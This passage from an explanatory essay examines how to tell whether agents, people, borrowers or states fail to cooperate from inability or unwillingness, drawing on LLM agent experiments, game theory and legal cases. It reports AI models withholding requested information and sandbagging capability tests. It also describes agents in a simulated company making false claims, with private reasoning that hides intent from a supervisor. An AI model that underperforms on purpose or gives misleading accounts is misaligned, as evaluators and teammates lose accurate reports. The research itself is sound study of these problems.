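Other figures support this. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 94.6 per cent of requests, one of the highest rates among the models. When requests were automated, it still answered 76.5 per cent, but it submitted only 60.7 per cent of the tasks it could finish, down from 95.4 per cent. Phrases about withholding appeared in only 0.1 per cent of its notes, which came from runs in which it completed an average of 27 tasks. o3-mini could therefore do very badly without writing anything about bargaining.

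Message volume is one possible explanation. Messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. Total traffic rose much less, from about 450 to 820 messages per run (from a little over two to about four per agent in each round), because o3-mini completed far fewer tasks. The software repeats its requests while a piece is missing, so requests pile up for an agent that falls behind. The agent may then answer late or neglect its own tasks.

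Message volume is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gemini-2.5-Pro exchanged about 630 messages per run in the same version and completed nearly every task. With twenty agents instead of ten, o3-mini's output per agent fell only from 10.3 to 9.4 tasks. But messages per agent rose by only about a fifth, which is too little to show what happens when messages per agent nearly double.

Two other figures from the twenty-agent runs can't be used. The share of finishable tasks submitted was calculated as the number of tasks completed divided by 400, the rough maximum for twenty agents, so its apparent fall from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent for o3-mini compares two different measures. The share of requests answered is 85 per cent of its ten-agent value for every model and for the simple program, a pattern that separate measurements would be unlikely to produce.

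GPT-5-mini had a similar problem to o3-mini. When software made the requests, it answered 65.0 per cent of them, up from 45.4 per cent, but its output halved. An experimenter could test whether the volume of requests was the cause by having the software request each piece once instead of every round. If output recovered, these two models were overloaded. The evidence for unwillingness would then come mostly from o3, whose output barely changed when software took over its requests.

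### Do newer models behave differently?

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models released since 2025. The closest evidence is in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 newer models. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after testing each function at only a few points. All five worked on the same functions, though nobody told them so, and each received a score for its own predictions. In one version they could use a shared message board. The prompt mentioned the board but not other agents, and it contained no request to share.

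Models that scored higher when working alone tended to post more. GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, and the weaker GPT-6 Luna posted none. Google's Argon 4 posted about 29, and access to the board raised its average score from 0.629 to 0.943 out of 1. But Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 all posted nothing, so capability is not the only factor.

These models' silence does not show refusal or inability, because they received no requests and may not have known that anyone would read their messages. The experiment measures whether agents share without being asked, whereas Yadav and colleagues measured whether agents answer when asked, and a model could easily do one and not the other.

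A model's willingness also depends on what it stands to gain. Gemini-2.5-Flash looked highly willing in the game where agents lose nothing by sharing. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) studied the same model in repeated games where agents can gain by defecting. Aggressive strategies came to dominate in up to 77 per cent of runs that started with a biased mix of strategies. A test where agents lose nothing by sharing therefore can't show how a model behaves when cooperating means giving something up.

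Explicit instructions may also matter less to newer models. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven et al.) repeated an earlier study of AI agents that share a limited resource. It found that older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. This suggests that instructions had a large effect on the 2025 models partly because those models had difficulty working out what a general goal required.

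*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that rewarding agents for sharing during training made them share more private information, and share it earlier. But the rate of failures labelled "information withholding" hardly changed, from 18.5 per cent before training to 18.7 per cent after. If these failures came only from a lack of motivation to share, the rewards should have reduced them.

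### People playing against a known robot

The agents that Yadav and colleagues tested dealt only with copies of themselves, so an agent that withheld information may have been retaliating against others that did the same. An experimenter can rule this out by giving each subject a partner with a fixed strategy and telling the subject what that strategy is. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), human subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they were told would retaliate permanently if they defected.

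In each round, a subject earned 75 points if both sides cooperated and 30 if both defected. A subject who defected while the computer cooperated earned 120, and one who cooperated while the computer defected earned 15. To maximise average earnings, a subject should always cooperate when *w*, the chance of another round, is above one half and always defect when it is below. The threshold is the same as with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

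This design removes several motives that are hard to separate when two people play. Subjects had no reason to fear exploitation, because they knew how the computer would respond. They also had no person to be generous to or punish. They passed a quiz on the rules before starting, and the screen showed the computer's next move before each choice.

In the main experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 games, four for each of six values of *w* between 0.1 and 0.7. Only two students and one online worker made the best choice every time. If they had ignored *w* and always made the same choice, 16 per cent of the students and 29 per cent of the online workers would have earned more.

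The clearest mistake was to cooperate after defecting in the same game. The computer defected in every round after a player's first defection, so cooperating then earned 15 points instead of 30 and could not improve any later round. With a human partner, the same move could be an offer to resume cooperation. Among the students, 52 per cent made this mistake at least once, as did 54 per cent of the online workers. About a quarter of the students and 30 per cent of the online workers made it in at least three of the 13 games long enough to allow it. Some may have been checking whether the computer behaved as described, but that hardly explains repeating the mistake in several games.

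Other subjects began by cooperating and defected later, apparently because they were trying to guess the last round. The chance of another round never changed, so if cooperation was the better choice at the start, it remained so. These late defectors were deliberately trying to earn more, but they misjudged how to do it. Practice seems to correct some mistakes and encourage others. Duffy and colleagues found that, with practice, late defection rose from 10 to 14 per cent of the students' games, while cooperation after defecting fell from 8 to 4 per cent.

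Subjects who did better on a test of careful reasoning earned more and were less likely to cooperate after defecting, which suggests that many of these errors came from a lack of understanding. Mistakes could also look like generosity. When the chance of another round was 0.4, more than half of the subjects in both groups cooperated in the first round, although defecting would have earned them more on average.

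A later group of students played longer games in person, and only 3 per cent of them made the best choice every time, so the errors were not confined to short games or online sessions. Observers of ordinary repeated games therefore probably mistake some errors for strategy. The results don't show how willing the subjects were to exploit people, because no choice in these experiments could harm another person.

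### Borrowers who stop paying

When an experiment isn't possible, an observer can sometimes find a comparison group that lacks one of the possible motives. Economists used this approach to find out why American homeowners stopped paying their mortgages after house prices fell in the late 2000s. Many were "underwater", meaning they owed more than their homes were worth. Some might have lost a job or fallen ill, while others might have been able to pay but decided that the house was no longer worth paying for.

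The second group are the defectors, because they accepted the loan and then saved money at the lender's expense. Earlier studies estimated that they accounted for 30 to 70 per cent of underwater defaults. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, put the figure at 6 per cent.

Much of the difference comes from how researchers treat missing information. When they measure inability poorly, they overestimate unwillingness. Suppose every borrower who defaults has suffered a financial shock, but the records show only 60 per cent of these shocks. The other 40 per cent of defaulters will look as though they could have paid, and a researcher who takes the records at face value will wrongly call them strategic.

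Ganong and Noel dealt with this by studying "above-water" borrowers, who defaulted although their homes were worth more than their debts. These borrowers had no reason to walk away from their homes, so something else must have made them stop paying. They could not always sell or borrow against the house quickly enough to avoid missing payments. The borrowers' records therefore show what defaults look like when falling house prices are not the cause, including all the gaps in the data.

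The main analysis used linked bank and mortgage records for 86,693 above-water and 52,519 underwater defaults. By the time they had missed three payments, the above-water defaulters' monthly income had fallen by an average of 0.928 of a mortgage payment compared with a year earlier. For the underwater defaulters it had fallen by 0.871. Among all underwater borrowers, including those who kept paying, it had fallen by only 0.009. If underwater defaulters had stopped paying solely because of their homes' value, their income should have looked like that of underwater borrowers in general. The share of underwater defaults that required some other setback is therefore

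(0.871 − 0.009) / (0.928 − 0.009) = 0.94.

The remaining 6 per cent are the strategic defaults. The records miss shocks in both groups, but the comparison is still valid as long as a setback reduces measured income by the same amount on average in both. Ganong and Noel checked this condition for unemployment and found that it held.

Next, they used regional differences in house prices to estimate that 30 per cent of underwater defaults would have been avoided if the borrowers had not been underwater. This includes the 6 per cent who defaulted only because of their homes' value, so another 24 per cent defaulted only because they had both a setback and an underwater mortgage. The remaining 70 per cent would have defaulted after the setback whatever their homes were worth.

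The 24 per cent resemble a teammate that sends its file if it gets either permission or payment. They would have kept paying if either their income had held up or their homes had kept their value, so calling them simply unable or unwilling would be incomplete. The difference matters when a lender chooses a response. Writing off enough debt that no borrower owed more than their home was worth would have prevented about 30 per cent of these defaults, while preventing the setbacks would have prevented 94 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 because either measure would have prevented the mixed cases.

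Ganong and Noel's estimate of strategic default stayed low in every year from 2008 to 2015 and under other definitions of default. It was higher, at about 13 per cent, among borrowers who owed more than 2.2 times the value of their homes, although that figure is much less certain. They also found little strategic default when they analysed a household survey using the same kind of comparison group. The new method therefore explains more of the change than the new data do.

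But the 6 per cent does not include everyone who could have paid. Ganong and Noel count as a setback anything that makes an above-water borrower default, including a decision to default to qualify for easier loan terms. In one case they cite, new defaults rose by 10 per cent after a lender offered generous new terms to borrowers in default. A borrower who could pay but stopped in order to get such terms would be a defector in the ordinary sense, though not by their measure.

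The same comparison could help to judge a team of AI agents. Suppose that error logs record a fault in 60 per cent of failures to share a file by agents that gain nothing from withholding it, and in 57 per cent of failures by agents that would save computing time by withholding it. About 95 per cent (57/60) of the second group's failures then probably came from faults too, even though the logs recorded no fault in 43 per cent of them. This assumes that faults are equally easy to detect in both groups, and that agents withholding files on purpose neither suffer faults nor fake them.

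## Can an agent's own explanation be trusted?

An agent's explanation of why it failed to cooperate is good evidence only if the agent would have given a different explanation for a different cause. For example, "I can't send the file" is evidence of inability if defectors usually say something else. Many computer systems rely on agents to report their own status, which works well as long as the agents have nothing to gain from a false report.

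### Agents that declare their status

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, wrote rules in the early 2000s for messages between software agents from different developers. Under the request protocol in FIPA (2002), an agent that receives a request either agrees or refuses. If it agrees, it must later report success or failure. At any point it may reply that it did not understand.

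FIPA (2002) defines these replies in a companion standard, the *Communicative Act Library*. An agent sends "failure" when it tried something it had thought feasible but did not complete it, for example because the file it tried to open did not exist. It sends "not understood" when it could not interpret a message and has not acted on it. It sends "refuse" to declare that the action is impossible for it, as when someone asks for a ticket without enough money in their account. An agent that could do the task but objects to it therefore has no accurate reply, because sending "refuse" would mean claiming that the task is impossible. The standard is inconsistent, though, since an agent also sends "refuse" when it does not want the other party to know the answer to a question.

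Google released a newer protocol, Agent2Agent, in April 2025. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), its first stable version dates from March 2026 and more than 150 organisations support it. One agent gives another a task and tracks it through a fixed set of states, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines. A task has "failed" if it finished with an error. It is "rejected" if the agent has decided not to perform it, which covers any agent that "can't or won't proceed".

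| Reply or state | What the agent declares | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse (2002 standard) | The action is impossible for it. | Usually inability |
| Failure (2002 standard) | It tried and did not finish. | Inability or noise |
| Not understood (2002 standard) | It could not interpret the message. | Lack of understanding |
| Rejected (Agent2Agent) | It can't or won't do the task. | Refusal or inability |
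| Failed (Agent2Agent) | The task ended with an error. | Inability or noise |
| Input required (Agent2Agent) | It needs something more from the user. | Often lack of information |
| Authentication required (Agent2Agent) | It needs proof of authorisation. | Lack of permission |

The last two states are the most useful to an agent waiting for a file, because they pause the task and show what is missing. "Rejected" ends the task. The agent can attach a message explaining why but doesn't have to, so the requester may not learn whether to offer help or better terms. The older standard requires a reason, but the agent may give just the word "true", which explains nothing.

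Neither protocol has a code for defection. A defector would never use one, because admitting that it could send a file but was keeping it to save computing time would invite a penalty. It can instead report "failed" or "rejected", or claim to have done the work.

The protocols do not ensure that agents are honest. FIPA notes that whether the receiver believes a message depends on whether it trusts the sender to be sincere and reliable. The 2002 standard does not cover agents that might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information. Agent2Agent assumes, as Ghumare explains, that the requester cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plans, so the requester has little to check the declared status against.

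### The incentive to plead inability

If agents that are unable to cooperate get help and defectors are penalized, a defector does best to say that it is unable. Suppose the waiting agent again starts with probabilities of 0.3 for defection, 0.2 for refusal and 0.5 for inability, and its teammate says that it can't send the file. Suppose also that an incapable teammate would always say this, a defector would say it nine times in ten, and a refuser would say it two times in ten because it usually objects openly. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.05 and 0.62. The claim nearly rules out refusal, but the odds of defection against inability fall only from 0.60 to 0.54.

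Generous help can also lead more agents to claim they are unable to cooperate, just as a mortgage lender's easier terms led more borrowers to default. But a team that treats every such claim as a lie will punish teammates who really are unable for reporting their problems, and they may stop doing so.

### Paying to check a claim

One remedy is to check claims before acting on them, even if checking uses some resources. Suppose refusers object openly and every defector claims to be unable to cooperate. A teammate that claims this is then a defector with probability 0.375 and incapable with probability 0.625. With the invented payoffs used earlier, helping an incapable teammate gains the team 8, helping a defector loses it 4, and penalising a defector gains it 6.

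- Helping without checking is worth 0.375 × (−4) + 0.625 × 8 = 3.5.
- Checking and then choosing the right response is worth 0.375 × 6 + 0.625 × 8 = 7.25, minus the cost of the check.

Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.75. Looking up whether the teammate has permission to share the file takes almost no time, but finding out whether the teammate understands the file's format may take more time than the file is worth.

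The team needn't check every claim of inability if the penalty for a false one is large enough. Suppose a defector loses 1 by sending the file. If it falsely claims to be unable, it gains 3 from the help it receives when the team believes it, and loses 9 when a check exposes it. If the team checks a share *p* of claims, a false claim yields 3(1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 3 − 12*p* on average. This is worse than the −1 from sending the file when *p* is above one third, so a defector that knows *p* will send the file.

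This calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false claim. If it exposes only half of them, the team has to check more than two thirds of claims. If it exposes fewer than a third, even checking every claim won't deter a defector with these payoffs. Checks that sometimes mistake honest teammates for liars are also dangerous, because those teammates then receive the same large penalty. And when the deterrent works, the checks find no liars, so the team may decide that they are a waste of money and stop checking, and defectors would again benefit from lying.

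### AI models that underperform on purpose

An AI model that does badly on a capability test may lack the skill, or it may be hiding the skill, which researchers call sandbagging. The difference matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a developer may conclude from a low score that a model needs few safeguards. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that underperformance is hard to detect because it is measured against the model's true ability, which the evaluator may not know.

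*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy and Bloom, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other team examined the models' answers and internal workings and tried training the models further, but could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming.

Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought the underperforming models up to their full performance, but some of the honest models improved too. If ten models in a hundred are hiding an ability, and training raises the scores of all ten and of a fifth of the other ninety, then 18 of the 28 models that improve are honest. A demonstration can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it already knew, so this training is more useful for finding out what a model can do than for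 deciding whether it was hiding the ability.

Doctors test for faked memory loss by asking questions with two possible answers, so a patient who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. On 50 such questions, a guesser would score 15 or less only about three times in a thousand. A patient who scores that low probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform and found that they did not show this below-chance pattern. Researchers have also trained detectors on models' internal activity. According to a survey of this work in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), the results vary from model to model and carry over poorly to other types of deception.

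Evaluators therefore have no reliable general way to recognise deliberate underperformance. Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained or instructed to underperform, so it is also uncertain how well the methods would work on a model that started underperforming on its own.

### Help that only an incapable agent wants

A team can avoid some of these checks by offering help that is useful only if an agent's claim is true. Suppose eight teammates say they don't know how to convert their files into the right format. Five are telling the truth and three are defectors.

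The team could give each of them extra computing time, at 4 per teammate, to work out the conversion by trial and error. Computing time is useful for anything, so all eight will accept it. The team uses 32 in total, 12 of it on defectors.

Alternatively, the team could offer a training session that costs it 5 per participant and takes up time worth 1 to each participant. A teammate that lacks the skill saves 4 in trial and error, so it gains 3 by attending. A defector already has the skill, so it would lose 1. If only the five honest teammates attend, the team spends 25. The session costs more per participant than the computing time, but its total cost is lower as long as it costs less than 6.40 per participant.

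A defector that skips the session also weakens its excuse, because it has turned down help with the problem it described. It may attend if it fears that its absence will give it away. But it can then no longer say that it doesn't know how to convert the file, so it has to send the file or find a new excuse.

The training works only if the team knows which ability is missing. It fails if agents can resell the help or use it for something else. An agent given permission to share one file, for example, could use that permission for other purposes if it came with access to the whole archive. The effort of accepting help can also deter the agents that need it. A long application form discourages agents that struggle with forms even more than it discourages defectors. Governments have used such narrow help in treaties. For example, technical assistance with the reports that the Montreal Protocol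 requires is of little use to a state that already knows how to write them.

### Reasons that an agent must not reveal

Both remedies treat a false claim of inability as a sign of defection, but agents with good reasons for refusing also make such claims. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated company in which personal AI agents assign work on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, are data scientists. One must work with Bob, an engineer, and the other with Dan, a product manager. Alice and Carol have both told colleagues in confidence that they avoid Bob because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. Their agents can read these messages but have instructions not to reveal or hint at anything private. Dan's agent runs the discussion and asks anyone who turns down a task to name the actual obstacle.

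When an agent that wants to keep its employee away from Bob is asked for a reason, it can give the real one, give a misleading one, or decline to explain. Declining usually leaves the work unassigned. The agent can also give up and accept the task with Bob. Deception is easy to recognise in this setting because both women are better prepared for the task with Bob. Alice, for instance, has told a colleague that she is not ready for the other task.

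Taraz and colleagues ran the simulation ten times with each of seven openly available models, which gave 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Among those 135, 41 made a false claim, usually about how well their employee suited the other task. Another 66 gave a true reason that was not their real one, and the remaining 28 mostly declined to explain. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

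The agents were refusing, but many of them claimed that they lacked the skill or time. An observer who discovered the lie might conclude that the agent was shirking, when it was protecting someone from harassment.

Stronger instructions to keep secrets made the agents less likely to reveal the real reason, but no more honest. The table shows what share of the 140 agents behaved in each way. An agent could reveal the real reason and still mislead, so the columns overlap.

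| Instruction about private matters | Revealed the real reason | Made a false claim | Gave a true but misleading reason | Did not mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Do not reveal or hint | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

An instruction never to lie did not help either. In another test, with five of the models, 30 of 100 agents made false claims with the instruction and 28 of 100 did without it.

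A second experiment gave Alice's agent a ready-made excuse. A colleague named George asked for an hour of her time at four o'clock, and Bob then proposed a meeting at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol presented the appointment with George as fixed in 8 of 10 runs. To test whether agents regarded it as fixed, Taraz and colleagues removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob. Her agent then asked George to move the appointment, or turned him down, in 58 of 62 runs. Ganong and Noel used the same logic when they compared two groups of borrowers.

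The other agents often suspected that something was wrong. In 82 runs with the strongest confidentiality instruction, a language model judge counted 187 times when an agent came to doubt what another had said, spread over 60 of the runs. A typical trigger was an easily avoided obstacle, such as a clash with one proposed meeting time. The count covers all doubts, whether or not they were correct.

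Agents could notice a poor excuse without working out the real reason behind it. In 62 of the 82 runs, one data scientist's agent at least considered that the other data scientist might also be avoiding Bob, usually because it knew its own employee's secret. Dan's agent had the same thought in 19 runs. Bob's agent had less information. In 32 of the 70 runs with the ordinary confidentiality instruction, another agent gave away that someone did not want to work with Bob, and Bob's agent worked this out in 29 of them. In the other 38, it explicitly considered the idea in eight runs, dismissing it in six and leaving it open in two.

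Reading the agents' private reasoning, which Yadav and colleagues used as evidence about o3, would have helped only partly. In the simulated company, 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false or unverified. But 18 of the 20 then argued themselves out of the doubt, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. A supervisor searching for a stated intention to deceive would have missed many of these agents.

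These results all come from one invented scenario, and some of the models recognised that it might be a test, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere. But the conflict is common. A company may be unable to explain a refusal without exposing a client, and a government may be unable to explain one without exposing a source.

The simplest improvement is to let agents decline without giving a reason. Agent2Agent allows this through its "rejected" state, which can be sent without a message. The requester learns less, but it doesn't receive a false reason and can look for someone else at once. Defectors can also use confidentiality to conceal their defection, so when the stakes are high, the agent could explain itself privately to someone both sides trust. In the simulation, the few agents that mentioned the harassment or a threat to quit mostly did so in private messages to the manager.

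### When is a state "unwilling or unable"?

International criminal law has a formal test for a similar distinction. Under Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the Court may not take a case that a state is already investigating or prosecuting unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so.

To decide whether a state is unwilling, the judges consider whether any of these apply:

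- The state is holding the proceedings to shield the accused from criminal responsibility.
- There has been an unjustified delay that is inconsistent with an intention to bring the accused to justice.
- The proceedings are not independent or impartial, and the way the state conducts them is inconsistent with that intention.

The judges treat a state as unable if its judicial system has totally or substantially collapsed or is unavailable and, as a result, the state cannot get hold of the accused or the necessary evidence, or cannot carry out its proceedings for some other reason. They can establish much of this from outside by finding out who holds the prisoner and which courts are open. To decide whether a state is unwilling, they have to infer its government's intentions from its conduct.

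Libya tested both halves of the article after its 2011 revolution. The Court had issued arrest warrants for Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the fallen ruler, and Abdullah al-Senussi, the former intelligence chief. The new government wanted to try both men at home. In May 2013 the judges ruled that Libya was unable to try Gaddafi. A militia in Zintan held him and would not hand him over, and the government could not secure some of the testimony it needed and had not found him a lawyer. That October they ruled that Libya was able to try al-Senussi, who was in government custody in Tripoli, although he had no lawyer either. Appeal judges upheld both rulings in 2014.

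In Gaddafi's case, the judges did not decide whether Libya was unwilling as well as unable to prosecute him, because either finding lets the Court keep a case. A waiting teammate usually needs to know which one applies, since it has to choose between penalizing the other agent and helping it.

Unlike a defector that pleads inability, Libya also had a reason to overstate what it could do, because it wanted to keep both cases. A government that wants someone else to try a dangerous defendant has a reason to plead weakness instead. The judges therefore had to consider which answer would benefit the state before deciding how much weight to give its account, and they required Libya to prove its claims with evidence.

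The test for unwillingness mainly guards against states that protect the accused. Al-Senussi's lawyers argued that Libya would not give him a fair trial, but the appeal judges held that unfairness counts as unwillingness only when it is so extreme that the proceedings cannot provide any genuine form of justice. In 2015 a court in Tripoli sentenced him to death, after a trial that United Nations observers judged fell short of international standards.

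## How much failure should be forgiven when mistakes happen?

How much failure an agent should forgive depends on how often mistakes happen and on what its partner would do if it could count on forgiveness. An agent that punishes every failure will eventually punish an honest mistake, but its partner has a reason to defect if failures are always forgiven.

### How one mistake traps two players

Suppose two agents, A and B, each hold files the other needs, and each decides every round whether to send one. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both agents play tit-for-tat. In the second round, A tries to send a file but the upload fails.

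| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

B retaliates in round 3 for the file it didn't receive. A cooperates in that round, copying B's earlier cooperation, then retaliates in round 4 for B's retaliation. Each agent now averages 2.5 per round instead of 3, although neither set out to exploit the other.

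Only another mistake can end this feud. If an agent that meant to withhold its file sends it by accident, both cooperate again. If an agent that meant to send its file fails to, both defect, and they keep defecting until another mistake starts a new feud. In a long game, the agents therefore spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half of it feuding and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average payoff is ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25, the same as if each tossed a coin before every move.

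Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because it delays the first feud but also makes each feud last longer. If each player makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, a feud lasts about 50 rounds. Two players who both retaliate permanently do even worse, because the first mistake leaves them with a payoff of about 1 per round for the rest of the game.

A player loses far fewer points by forgiving a single defection than by getting into a feud. If the defection was a mistake by a partner who plays tit-for-tat, forgiving it saves about half a point per round for 50 rounds, or 25 points. If the partner always defects, forgiving it once loses 1 point. A player should therefore forgive a lone defection even if the chance that it was a mistake is only about 4 per cent. The case for retaliating depends on what partners will do once they expect forgiveness.

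### Generous tit-for-tat

A player using generous tit-for-tat cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability *q* after its partner defects. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund calculated how large *q* can be before the partner gains by defecting, and found that two temptations limit it.

- Defecting once. The partner gains 2 by taking 5 instead of 3. If it then returns to cooperating, it meets retaliation with probability 1 − *q*, which costs it 3. Defecting doesn't pay if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most one third.
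- Defecting in every round. The partner gets 5 when the player forgives and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4*q*. This is no better than 3 if *q* is at most one half.

The smaller of the two limits applies, so with these payoffs a player can forgive at most one defection in three. In general, the share of defections forgiven, *q*, can be no larger than the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the temptation, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff for mutual defection and *S* the payoff of an exploited cooperator.

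This calculation assumes that the game will almost certainly continue. If it might not, a partner who defects may escape retaliation because the game ends, and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3*w*), where *w* is the chance of another round. When *w* is 0.9, a player can forgive only about 26 per cent of defections. When *w* is two thirds, the player can't forgive any, and this is also the lowest *w* at which ordinary tit-for-tat deters a single defection.

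When both players forgive one defection in three, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. They average about 2.97 points per round when 1 per cent of moves are mistakes, compared with 2.25 without forgiveness, and about 2.69 when one move in eight is a mistake. But forgiveness also benefits a constant defector, who gets 2.33 per round from a generous player, compared with 1 from an ordinary tit-for-tat player after the first round. The generous player gets only 0.67.

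### Contrition, win-stay lose-shift and waiting for a second defection

A player using contrite tit-for-tat ends feuds by keeping track of who was at fault, rather than by chance as in generous tit-for-tat. If it has defected by mistake, it cooperates in the next round and accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. In the example above, A would cooperate in round 3 while B retaliated, and both would cooperate from round 4. Each would earn 5 over the two disrupted rounds, only 1 less than without the mistake.

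This works only if both players agree on what happened. Suppose A's file arrived but B looked in the wrong folder. B retaliates, and A, which knows it sent the file, sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates too. B sees no excuse for that either, so they keep retaliating as two ordinary tit-for-tat players would. A contrite player that relies on its partner's account is also vulnerable to false accusations. Its partner could say "your last file never arrived" before each defection and collect 5 every time.

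Win-stay lose-shift does not need to track who was at fault. A player repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. When A defects by mistake, it gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The rule also restores cooperation after a player misperceives a move, but takes one round longer.

Win-stay lose-shift is weak because it punishes defection for only one round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once against it gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. If the game might end before the second round, defecting is better. A constant defector does well too, averaging 3 per round to its opponent's 0.5, because a player using win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. That player will also exploit an unconditional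 cooperator, since an accidental defection earns 5 and the rule is to repeat whatever succeeded.

A player using tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single mistake causes no retaliation. But a partner that alternates between defection and cooperation never triggers retaliation either. That partner averages 4 points per round, while the lenient player averages 1.5.

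| Rule | After one mistaken defection | Partner that exploits the rule | Partner's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Feud until another mistake | Constant defector, in the first round only | About 1 |
| Generous, forgiving one third | Two retaliations on average | Constant defector | 2.33 |
| Contrite | One retaliation | False accuser, if believed | Up to 5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | Constant defector | 3 |
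| Tit-for-two-tats | No retaliation | Alternator | 4 |

An alternator is easy to catch by counting its defections over a longer period. If mistakes affect 5 per cent of moves, a sincere cooperator has a 1.6 per cent chance of defecting more than three times in 20 rounds. An alternator would defect about ten times. A partner that knew the threshold could defect three times in every 20 rounds and raise its average payoff from 3 to 3.3, but that is far less than the 4 it could get by alternating.

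*Test-then-Punish* (2026) is about games in which the players agree to choose their moves at random in fixed proportions, so no single move proves a breach. Each player keeps testing whether the other's moves fit the agreement, and starts punishing once there is strong enough evidence that they don't. This can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough, although one version of the test only handles partners who deviate in the same way throughout.

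### What people do when moves can go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle such mistakes. Their 384 subjects played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. After every round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a subject 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. In most sessions, a computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Subjects learned when the computer had reversed their own choice, but they saw only their partner's resulting move.

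Fudenberg and colleagues measured two kinds of tolerance. Subjects were *lenient* if they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, and *forgiving* if they returned to cooperation after starting to retaliate. The table covers the last four games of each session.

| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
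| 4 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

When the benefit was 8, leniency rose from 42 to 77 per cent when subjects knew that one move in 16 would go wrong. Many said afterwards that they had given a partner the benefit of the doubt. Subjects who gave more money to a stranger at the end of the session had been no more lenient than the rest, so kindness doesn't seem to explain this.

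Subjects also became much more lenient when the benefit rose from 3 to 4. With a benefit of 3, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and it would have earned the most against the strategies subjects used. Forgiving people is a poor policy when they have no good reason to cooperate.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which mix of 20 candidate strategies best fitted the subjects' choices. In the three treatments with higher benefits and an error rate of 1/8, lenient strategies accounted for about 60 per cent of subjects and tit-for-tat for less than 10 per cent. The researchers found no sign of win-stay lose-shift at that error rate, even where it is an equilibrium. Subjects may have found it odd to resume cooperating just after both sides had defected, as that strategy requires.

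With a benefit of 8, tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 points per game against this mix, tit-for-tat 29.0, permanent retaliation 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. Tit-for-tat did almost as well as tit-for-two-tats, probably because games of about eight rounds limit the points lost to mutual retaliation. Defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy in use, but nobody seems to have tried it. The estimates therefore show that leniency worked well against these subjects, but they don't show whether it would still work once people learned to exploit it.

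About 23 per cent of subjects in this treatment were constant defectors, so the timing of a defection helps show whether it was a mistake. Suppose all the other subjects intend to cooperate at first, and the observer's own moves have all come out as cooperation. By Bayes' rule, a partner's defection in the first round has only a 32 per cent chance of being a mistake. The chance rises to 77 per cent if the partner defects for the first time in the second round, and to 96 per cent if the first defection comes in the third. A rule that treats a partner's first defection the same way whenever it occurs ignores this evidence, which the Bayesian Reciprocator described earlier uses.

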